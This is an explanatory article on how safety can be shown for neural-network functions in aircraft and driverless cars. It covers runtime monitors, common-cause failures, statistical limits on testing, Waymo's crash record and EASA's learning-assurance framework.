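Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of such crashes. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved in its *Auto GCAS*. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade the system.

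These saves are good evidence that a simple guard can rescue an aircraft from a failure whose cause it cannot detect. Auto GCAS does not measure whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. But the number of saves alone does not give a failure rate, because that also requires the number of times the system should have acted and did not.

Auto GCAS also doesn't need to be as reliable as a guard for an autopilot would. The Air Force added it to aircraft that trained pilots were already flying, so it would have been worth having even if it had missed half of the dangerous dives. A guard for the runway-finding network would be the reason for letting the autopilot carry passengers at all, and each failure it missed could cause an accident that a conventional aircraft would have avoided.

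### When a guard can work

Auto GCAS works because ground collisions meet three conditions: equipment independent of the component being guarded can measure the danger, a safe action exists, and there is time to take it.

An altitude limit for a drone meets all of them. Suppose a neural network steers a drone that must stay below 120 metres. A pressure sensor measures its height, and a backup system can stop the climb. If the drone climbs at no more than 5 metres per second and the backup needs two seconds to stop it, a monitor that triggers at 110 metres will hold the limit. The designers could set the trigger a few metres lower to allow for sensor errors. Nobody needs to know whether the network climbed because of a strange cloud or a fault in its training.

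Checking whether the network has found the real runway is much harder. The obvious monitor would compare the network's result with a satellite position and the runway database, but if the satellite position were accurate and dependable enough to expose every dangerous error, the autopilot could use it to land and would not need the network.

A less accurate check still catches large errors. Suppose the satellite position is accurate to within 30 metres, so the monitor tolerates disagreements of up to 50 metres to avoid false alarms. It would reject most rivers and catch a runway that the network placed 200 metres too far away. But it would accept a sideways error of 20 metres, which is enough to miss a runway 18 metres wide.

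The safe action on an approach is normally to climb away and try again, which gets harder as the aircraft descends. Daedalean's guidance stops about 550 metres before the runway, which leaves a pilot about 15 seconds at 70 knots. An autopilot that follows the network to touchdown could receive a wrong position two seconds before landing, when there may be no time to climb away.

Auto GCAS would not help, because under its requirements it must not activate during landings. A landing aircraft is supposed to reach the ground, so a predicted collision with the terrain does not distinguish a good landing from a crash. Under the coverage rule in F3269, the maker would have to find another monitor for the last seconds of the landing or prohibit the autopilot from using the network during them.

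An action that avoids one danger can create another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone at the same time. If separate backups handle these dangers, the switch may have to let the aircraft enter the zone to avoid hitting the ground. Climbing away from a false runway could similarly take an aircraft towards other traffic, so the backup has to account for other dangers as well as the network's error.

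### Detecting unfamiliar images

If no other equipment can check the network's answer, a monitor can check whether the image is one the network should be able to handle. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each image differs from the training data. In one common method, the detector records the internal numbers that the network produces for its training images. In flight, it measures how far a new image's numbers are from the recorded ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

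Cima and colleagues say that guaranteeing a network's performance on unseen data requires checking that inputs fit the intended distribution. This check is not enough on its own, because even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss the network's failures on ordinary-looking ones.

Existing detectors of unfamiliar images make many errors. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues showed that several kinds of model trained on photographs of dogs, trucks and horses rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than those photographs. OpenOOD, a benchmark for these detectors, includes tests with unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar categories. On these tests in the 2023 version, a standard baseline compared one familiar and one unfamiliar image, chosen at random, and rated the unfamiliar one as more unusual only about three times in four. The tests used everyday photographs rather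 than images of runways, but a detector would face a similar difficulty with a river between two bridges, which is unfamiliar but resembles a runway.

Developers can lower the detector's threshold to catch more unfamiliar images, but this also produces more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, an approach with 500 images will produce about five false alarms. Requiring ten flagged images in a row before sounding an alarm would remove most of them, but at six images a second it would add 1.7 seconds of delay. Christensen and colleagues note that pilots already get frequent false alerts from TCAS II, the collision-warning system on today's airliners, and that these add to their workload.

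### When one cause defeats both protections

Even a small share of common-cause failures can undo most of a monitor's benefit. Suppose the network gives dangerously wrong guidance on one landing in 10,000 and the monitor misses one such failure in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, the probability of undetected wrong guidance is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per landing.

Now suppose that 5% of the network's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun in both cameras. The probability becomes

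10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 10⁻³) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶.

That is about 50 times worse, and improving the monitor's performance on the other 95% would hardly change it. The table shows the result for other shares and the most severe class of failure condition whose limit each result would meet.

| Failures that also blind the monitor | Undetected wrong guidance per landing | Most severe class permitted |
|---|---|---|
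| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous, within the FAA's tolerance |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Major |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Major |

None of these results is good enough for a catastrophic failure condition. Reaching 10⁻⁹ with this network would require a monitor that misses no more than one failure in 100,000, counting misses from every cause.

A manufacturer would struggle to measure directly what share of the AI's failures the monitor also misses. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of them, it would need to record 299 independent failures and find that the monitor caught every one. If the AI fails once in 10,000 landings, that would take about three million landings. Engineers can produce failures faster in simulation, but only the kinds they know how to simulate.

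They therefore have to argue from the design that the failures are independent, and shared causes are easy to overlook. A monitor with its own camera and software would still have repeated the distance error from the Florida flights if it had taken the runway width from the same faulty database.

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, published in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, which was for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million test cases. Most of the programs almost never failed, but in 1,255 cases at least two failed. That was far more than would be expected if the programs failed independently, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence.

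Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same cases even if the teams didn't copy one another, because some cases are hard for everyone. The experiment used student programs for one problem, so its numbers don't carry over to aircraft. A second version could still be useful, since when one program failed, a given second program usually did not. But the experiment is strong evidence against multiplying two systems' failure rates just because different people built them.

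Neural networks also seem to fail on the same hard cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared which images different vision networks misclassified and found remarkably similar errors, even when the networks' internal structures differed. A second network that looks for runways in the same kind of image is therefore a poor monitor for the first, especially if both learned from the same photographs. A monitor that uses a satellite receiver and some geometry code is less likely to fail at the same time as the first network.

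### The pilot as a backup

The same comparison gives a reason to use a human as the monitor. The people in it shared the networks' errors only slightly more often than expected by chance, so a pilot may easily spot a river that fools the network. ASTM's standard also allows a human to serve as the backup. A pilot can use information that no designer thought to give an automated monitor, such as a sense that the town is on the wrong side.

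This protection depends on the pilot noticing the error in time. During the development of the 737 MAX, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. If a pilot took that long to respond after Daedalean's guidance ended, about five seconds would remain before the aircraft reached the runway. The person who notices must also be able to act. In the 2016 dive, the instructor recognised the danger and called out before Auto GCAS acted, but he had no control over the student's aircraft.

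People also monitor less carefully when a computer is monitoring too. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, and some had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. When the computer failed to give an alert, these students noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who never had the computer. The participants were not airline crews, but trained pilots would have little chance to learn from experience to distrust the network. If it gives dangerous guidance on one landing in 10,000, a pilot who makes 500 landings a year will see it about once in 20 years.

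Long use of automation can also weaken the skills pilots need to act as a backup. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A pilot would use these skills to catch a false runway. Regular landings without the guidance could help preserve them.

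The pilot's errors may not be independent of the network's either, because haze and low sun affect eyes as well as cameras. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot catches 99% of wrong guidance in clear air and 50% in haze. If failures happened only in clear air, one in 100 would get past the pilot. But if nine out of ten happen in haze, the share that gets past is

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 50% ≈ 45%.

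If the network fails once in 10,000 landings, about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per landing go uncorrected, several times the limit for a major failure condition. An authority that counts the pilot as a safeguard should therefore ask how well pilots detect errors in the conditions where the network makes them. Simulator tests are a practical way to measure this for known conditions, but the pilots should not know that an error is coming.

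### What containment makes unnecessary

A good monitor and backup system can enforce limits on altitude, speed, structural load or where a drone may fly, even if no one knows why or under which conditions the model fails. This is because sensors measure the quantity being limited, and the backup works whatever the model has done. Such a system can also prevent collisions with the ground outside of landing, as long as the terrain map and the aircraft's position are accurate.

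Even then, someone needs a rough idea of how often the model fails, because each failure is a time the backup has to work. If the backup fails once in 10,000 uses and the model triggers it on one flight in 100, both fail on one flight in a million. If the model triggers it on one flight in 100,000, both fail on one in a billion. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not a substitute for some confidence in the complex function. They also advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job, since it adds cost and more parts that can fail.

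Containment protects against only some of the runway-finding network's errors. High on the approach, a satellite check can catch the large errors, and the aircraft has time to climb away. A pilot with a display can often catch them too in clear weather. Close to the ground, an autopilot needs protection within seconds against errors of a few metres. Unless other equipment can measure the position that accurately, the maker still has to know how often the network makes such errors and in which conditions.

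## What testing and service experience can prove

The most direct way to learn how often the runway-finding network goes wrong is to use it and count its errors. Engineers can do this without explaining how the network works or listing the conditions that cause errors, as long as the hours on test resemble the hours in service. But measuring the rate of very rare failures takes a very long time.

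### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After a failure-free run, engineers can reject any rate so high that such a run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot reject is given by

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After a thousand failure-free hours, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000 per hour. For the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour they need three billion hours. With 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, this would take

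3,000,000,000 / (10,000 × 3,000) = 100 years.

A single failure along the way would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, or 158 years.

Airlines could collect this evidence without risking passengers by running the network in the background on ordinary flights and comparing its output with the position from other equipment. If each of the 10,000 aircraft landed 1,500 times a year, a year without a dangerous error would support a rate below 2 in 10 million landings. That is valuable evidence, but the rate is still 200 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The test would also omit the images the network would receive after its own mistakes, because the crew keeps the aircraft on the right path.

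### Attempts to shorten the test

Some engineers object that software has no failure rate, because it does not wear out and always gives the same output for the same input. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that a program is simply correct or incorrect, but point out that its inputs arrive unpredictably. If each input has a probability p of exposing a mistake and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

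1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

Engineers use this same exponential formula for hardware. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then asked whether anything could make the test short enough to be practical.

One way to estimate reliability is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed successive bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the level a flight control system would need, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. To reach that level, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

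Testing software faster than real time helps only when the system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way saves little time.

The remaining idea is to have separate teams write several programs and use the majority output. Suppose each of three programs runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. Testing for independence would again take too long. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not detect it. The same reasoning applies to the runway-finding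 network and its monitor.

Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on proving by experiment that it is met, and found neither "very appealing". Aviation chose the second option for software when it adopted development assurance.

### What a failure-free record predicts

In the same year two other researchers reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect next. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

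t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, but only a one in ten chance of getting through the next 9,000. For even odds of another billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion.

Real engineers know more than this observer, and Littlewood and Strigini include their earlier beliefs through two numbers, a and b:

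[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a.

If a is 1, then b is effectively the number of failure-free hours that the observer credits to the program before testing starts. If engineers can test for 1,000 hours and want even odds of a million more without a failure, they need b to be 999,000. The test then provides about a thousandth of their confidence, and the rest comes from what they believed beforehand.

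Engineers would have to justify that belief, and a good development process supports it less than they might hope. If a company has used a method on n projects and all n met their reliability targets, an observer with no other knowledge would again put the chance that the next one will at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, there is still one chance in 12 that the next project falls short. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new project may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

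### How prior confidence can reduce the hours

The best reply to these arguments is that engineers sometimes have strong grounds for believing that a program contains no relevant mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they suggested treating careful development as evidence for this "probability of perfection" rather than for any particular failure rate.

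The effect can be large. Suppose engineers can justify 90% confidence that a small monitor program is perfect, and it then runs for some period without failing. If it is imperfect, the failure rate most worrying for the next equal period is roughly the one that gives it an even chance of surviving each period. The probability of a failure in the next period is then at most about

(0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 2.6%,

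compared with 50% for the observer who knows nothing. The 90% is an invented figure, and a real team would have to defend it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that experts' doubts about such claims need a formal treatment, since nobody can be certain that a claim about reliability is true.

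Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini likewise deny setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, on the reliability that can be demonstrated. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and faster computers have moved it by making very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt about such tests is whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and can detect wrong answers.

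A few lines of code that compare two positions could plausibly have a high probability of perfection. The runway-finding network cannot, because its developers already know that it makes mistakes. They could still claim that the whole landing system never turns those mistakes into dangerous guidance, but their confidence would have to come from the monitor and the backup. A good causal account of the network would also justify more confidence before testing, so mechanistic understanding has a practical use even if it never becomes complete.

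### New surroundings and new versions

A failure-free record applies to one version of a system under one mix of conditions. In Pai's account, a frozen network's failure probability is the combined probability of the inputs it gets wrong. Those inputs stay the same until somebody retrains the network, but their probabilities change when the aircraft flies somewhere else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network fails on every landing with low sun and a wet runway, and on no others. Those conditions occur on one landing in 100,000 in Arizona and one in 500 on the Norwegian coast in winter. The network will probably complete 20,000 landings in Arizona without a failure, and the 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 1.5 failures in 10,000 landings. The true rate on the Norwegian coast in winter is 20 in 10,000, about 13 times that bound.

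An update leaves the mix of conditions the same but changes which inputs cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair could make a program worse by any amount, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. Engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining a network as they can trace a change to conventional code, so it is harder to argue that most of the network's old record still applies.

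The maker therefore has to choose between correcting known errors and keeping all the evidence it has collected. If it updated the network every year, even the fleet of 10,000 aircraft would collect only 30 million hours on each version. That many hours without a failure would support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the catastrophic limit.

### A proposed statistical certificate

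In April 2026 Levy and Perl proposed a way to certify neural networks by their failure rates without looking inside them. A public authority would first fix an acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes that the network must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The maker would then show by sampling that the network meets the limit. Levy and Perl describe the procedure for an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians:

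1. Choose an image in which the network correctly finds a pedestrian.
2. Make many copies with random changes inside the permitted range.
3. For each copy, record how much confidence the network assigns to its highest-ranked wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescale them if they do not.
5. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold.
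6. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The network passes if the final figure is no higher than the authority's limit. Anyone can repeat the test on a later version, and the public can see how much risk the authority has accepted. The best feature of the proposal is that it separates this value judgement from the measurement.

The statistical part is much weaker at the level Levy and Perl suggest, which is aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour. They calculate the margin in step 6 with Hoeffding's inequality, the formula given earlier for test sets. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ and a 1% chance of being wrong, it gives

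ln(200) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images.

At a million images a second, the test would take about 84,000 years. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give this number. They acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. Their braking example is a proof of concept without measured results.

Another problem is that the calculation in step 5 assumes the bell curve keeps its shape where there are no data. On a normal distribution, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the average, while a sample of 1,000 scores rarely extends much beyond three. If one altered image in 100,000 triggers an unusual failure, a sample of 1,000 would miss it 99% of the time, and the network could receive a certificate for a failure rate 10,000 times lower than the true one. Levy and Perl recognise that sampling could miss a narrow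 but catastrophic weakness. In tests on the small ACAS Xu networks, the method's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations, which is good support for using it at moderate failure rates.

The procedure also starts from images that the network already gets right. It therefore leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in the original photograph, and it would leave out the river in Florida. The certificate would measure how well correct answers stay correct under small disturbances, so an authority would still need a separate estimate of how often the network is wrong on the original images.

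### Why road vehicles are easier to measure

Counting works much better for cars, because people accept far more deaths on the road and drive enormous distances. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the 3/n rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the distance without a death needed to show that a driverless car is no worse is

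3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

At an average of 30 miles per hour, human driving results in about one death every three million hours. That rate is more than 300 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

Waymo's robotaxis have now almost covered the distance that seemed daunting in 2016. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts and intervals below are calculated from its published crash reductions and treat the human benchmark as exact.

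| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,030 | 185 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Pedestrian injured | 92 | 6 | 93% | 86–98% |

Chance alone cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The more important uncertainty is in the human benchmark, which the intervals leave out.

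Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and mileage records in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,030 to about 700, and the estimated reduction in them would fall from 82% to about 73%. Waymo does not correct the number of serious crashes in this way, which probably favours the human drivers. The counts for both Waymo and human drivers include crashes that somebody else caused.

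### Independent checks and the missing evidence on deaths

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, found a similar pattern in a study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

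The IIHS results varied widely between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Because robotaxi companies must report even trivial contacts, the researchers also had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They kept only 22% of the 736 they reviewed.

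Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites the argument that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because it sets new vehicles full of expensive sensors against the average car, which may be old and have a distracted driver. It also reports the view of Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures. Both criticisms have some merit, but neither explains away a reduction of more than 80% in injuries. They are more about why the cars are safer, and whether the average hides particular weaknesses, than about whether fewer people have been hurt so far.

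The data are not yet sufficient to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The company groups deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic reports that it has not driven far enough to assess deaths separately. At the rate in the RAND calculation, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Zero deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing that a system is no worse than human drivers, and one or two would fall far short. The RAND rate is also national, so it is a poor match for city streets without freeways. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but this is inferred from how the two are related rather than counted directly.

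Waymo has also changed its software while accumulating its record. The miles to June 2026 cover at least two versions because of the school-bus recall of December 2025. An average over several versions is good evidence about the company's past performance but somewhat weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

### The comparative argument

Waymo's results support an argument for deployment that does not depend on explaining the network. People will travel whether or not driverless cars are available, and human drivers will kill some of them. If a driverless car causes fewer deaths per mile, then

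lives saved = miles × (human death rate − system death rate).

An authority that withholds the system until its failures are fully explained therefore allows preventable deaths, even though nobody can name the people who die.

Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves developed this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled the consequences of allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and compared this with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. Part of the gain came from the assumption that cars improve with experience on the road.

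Waymo estimated that its cars prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days when they were driving over four million miles a week. If that is right, taking a fleet of that size off the road for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes.

Littlewood and Strigini had made a similar point in 1993 about robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, even if nobody could show that it met the standard for an airliner.

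### Choosing the human for comparison

The average driver is a convenient baseline, but the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose a driverless car is 10% safer than the average driver, while sober, attentive drivers are 30% safer than average. A sober, attentive driver who switches to the driverless car then faces more risk, and a drunk driver who switches faces much less, so the total effect on safety depends on who switches.

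The right baseline is whatever would happen if the authority refused approval. For a robotaxi, this might be a professional driver in a fairly new car with automatic braking, or a bus. Waymo's injury crash rate is low enough that it would still be safer than many reasonable baselines. A system that is only 10% safer than the average driver, like the one in RAND's early-deployment scenario, could easily be no safer than a stricter baseline.

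### One fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but thousands of cars running the same software could all make the same mistake on the same day, for example after a faulty update or in the first heavy snow. A comparison of average crash rates does not show this risk until such a failure has happened.

A hypothetical fleet would prevent 100 deaths a year but have a 1% chance each year of a shared fault that kills 20,000 people. On average, the fault would kill 200 people a year, so the fleet would do more harm than good. Yet it would have a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without the fault, and its crash statistics would look excellent throughout.

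More cars do not solve this problem. For faults that strike the whole fleet at once, n in the 3/n rule is the number of separate opportunities for such a fault, such as updates or winters, not the number of miles. Ten winters without such a fault are still consistent with a yearly probability of up to about 26%, however many cars were on the road. The operator therefore needs other protections, such as releasing an update to a few cars first and being able to stop the whole fleet quickly. Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, who can't all be retrained overnight, because one correction can reach every car.

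### Who bears the risk

A system can reduce total deaths and still make some people less safe. If it saves 50 car occupants a year but kills 10 more pedestrians, under the comparative argument it counts as saving 40 lives. The pedestrians may reasonably object that they never chose to ride in the car and receive little of the benefit.

Human drivers already impose risks on pedestrians without their consent, so lack of consent is not a sufficient objection to driverless cars. The stronger objection is that they could make one group worse off for the benefit of another, and an authority can check for that. Waymo's published figures show large reductions in injury crashes overall and in those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. However, these groups are broad. A weakness around school buses would mainly endanger children, and it might not show up in the figures for all pedestrians.

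### When the alternative is an airline crew

The comparative argument is much weaker for airline flying. Only 16 people died in about 192 million flight hours on American scheduled airlines between 2010 and 2020, so even a system that prevented every one of those deaths would have saved fewer than two lives a year. By contrast, people drive about three trillion miles a year on American roads, where the death rate in the RAND calculation implies more than 30,000 deaths annually.

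Collecting evidence that a new system matches this record would also take a long time. If each of the 16 deaths had been a separate accident, the rate would be one fatal accident in 12 million hours, and the 3/n rule would require 36 million hours without one. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need 12 years. The true requirement is higher, because some accidents kill more than one person. Meanwhile, an unproven autopilot could cause a disaster on any of those flights. Early approval would bring little benefit and could do great harm, so the reasoning that supports quick deployment on the road supports caution in airliners.

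Small private aeroplanes are a more promising case, because their pilots have far more accidents, many of them during landing. EASA has proposed taking this kind of net safety benefit into account. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots in daylight and good visibility have one serious landing accident in 100,000 landings. A thousand aeroplanes that each made 100 landings a year with the network's display would reach 300,000 landings in three years. If there were no serious landing accidents in that time, that would be enough to show that the rate is no worse with the display. The count would have to include accidents that pilots cause while using the display, as well as those caused by wrong positions from the network. A display that is nearly always right could still increase accidents if pilots stopped looking out of the window.

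## How aviation regulators plan to approve learned systems

No single test can show whether the runway-finding network is safe enough, so EASA and the FAA plan to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence: a hazard assessment, controls on the training data, test results, limits on use, and backups. EASA is writing a general framework that will become regulation for every part of aviation. The FAA approves projects one at a time under its existing rules and intends to write general guidance as it gains experience.

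### How much authority the system has

EASA first asks what the system does and what it leaves to a person. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA describes four levels of AI. The landing examples below are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Landing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A program that sorts recorded runway images after the flight |
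| 1 | Helps a person to take in information, analyse it or decide | A display that highlights the runway |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | An autopilot that follows the network while a pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | An autopilot that lands with no pilot able to take over |

A person can still override the system at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects the first Level 3B approval in 2050.

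EASA bases the amount of evidence it demands on both a system's level of authority and the harm it could cause, because systems with more authority aren't always more dangerous. A Level 3 system might only adjust the cabin lights, while a Level 1 display can contribute to a fatal accident if a pilot trusts it in haze.

### Learning assurance

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests that check each stage. Learning assurance is EASA's name for the planned evidence that a model's data, training and testing justify trust in it, and it adds a second V in the middle, which makes a W. For the runway-finding network, the work would go roughly as follows:

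1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned part from those for the whole system, including its accuracy and its operational design domain.
2. They collect and label images, check them against that domain, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose a type of network, an error measure and a training procedure, and record the reasons.
4. They train the network and use the validation images to choose between versions.
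5. They test the chosen version on images that played no part in steps 3 and 4.
6. They convert the network into the form that will run on the aircraft.
7. They test the converted network on the flight computer or a close equivalent.
8. They check independently that the data and the training met their requirements, then test the network as part of the whole system.

Step 7 repeats much of step 5 because conversion can change the network. Suppose the training computer stores parameters between −1 and 1 with many decimal places, and the flight computer allows only 256 evenly spaced values. Rounding can then change each parameter by up to 0.004. If a unit in the network multiplies 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, by separate parameters and adds the results, the rounding errors would typically shift the sum by about 0.07, but could shift it by almost 4 if they were all in the same direction. A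 test of the original network would not show how large the shift was.

The W-shaped process partly replaces the lost link from requirements to code. An auditor can trace a requirement such as "reject rivers" to a data requirement for images of rivers, then to those images and the model's test results on them. EASA justifies this focus on data by noting that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it.

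The chain works only if somebody thinks of rivers. If nobody does, the records would at least show afterwards that the images contained none.

### Explanations for engineers and for crews

EASA asks for explanations but not for mechanistic understanding. Its conference paper says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. In its 2024 guidance, EASA separates explanations by audience, placing those for development and post-flight use under AI assurance and those given during operation under human factors.

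The first kind is for developers, certification staff and accident investigators. They have time for methods that take days, such as altering a signal inside the network and measuring the effect. Investigators also need a recording of the network's inputs and outputs.

A pilot 15 seconds from the runway needs something much simpler, such as the message "Guidance unreliable: low contrast". The pilot would know what to do after reading it, whereas a coloured map of influential pixels would take time to interpret and could make a wrong answer more convincing. The reason given must also be correct. If the display shows "low contrast" when the real problem is an unfamiliar runway, the pilot may trust the guidance again as soon as the haze clears.

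A maker could satisfy both audiences without knowing why its network mistakes a river for a runway. It is reasonable for regulators to require no more than that, given how little interpretability research can establish about large networks, but "explainability" in the rules then means less than many passengers would assume.

### When the model cannot be opened far enough

EASA's guidance has a separate step for the remaining risk, called AI safety risk mitigation. After planning the learning assurance and the explanations, the maker must judge whether they cover enough of the risk and, if they don't, add another layer of protection, such as a monitor that disconnects the network and switches to a conventional backup. This layer is more likely to be necessary when the function is more critical or the system has more authority, but relevant experience in service can reduce the need for it.

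A maker can therefore make up for missing knowledge with another kind of protection. Deciding how much is "enough" takes judgement, and two competent certification teams could disagree.

In its 2024 guidance, EASA anticipates no approvals for learned components at development assurance levels A and B, which in an airliner normally correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. For now, it also doesn't allow a part of an AI-based system to be assigned a lower level on the grounds that other parts protect against its errors. This seems to rule out an attractive design, in which a level A monitor guards against errors by a level C network. EASA intends to revisit both limits as experience grows.

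The same assurance level can cover failures of different severity on different aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could cause loss of control, because a crash would endanger far fewer people than an airliner crash would. A rule that bars learned models from levels A and B therefore keeps them out of the most dangerous functions on airliners, but could still allow them in functions that could crash a small drone.

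### From a three-page condition to proposed rules

Before EASA had any rules for neural networks, some companies proposed to put trained networks in aircraft they wanted to certify. EASA responded with a special condition, an extra requirement for a novel feature that the normal rules do not cover. EASA's three-page *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) requires a company to meet every applicable objective in EASA's guidance and to plan the system's development accordingly.

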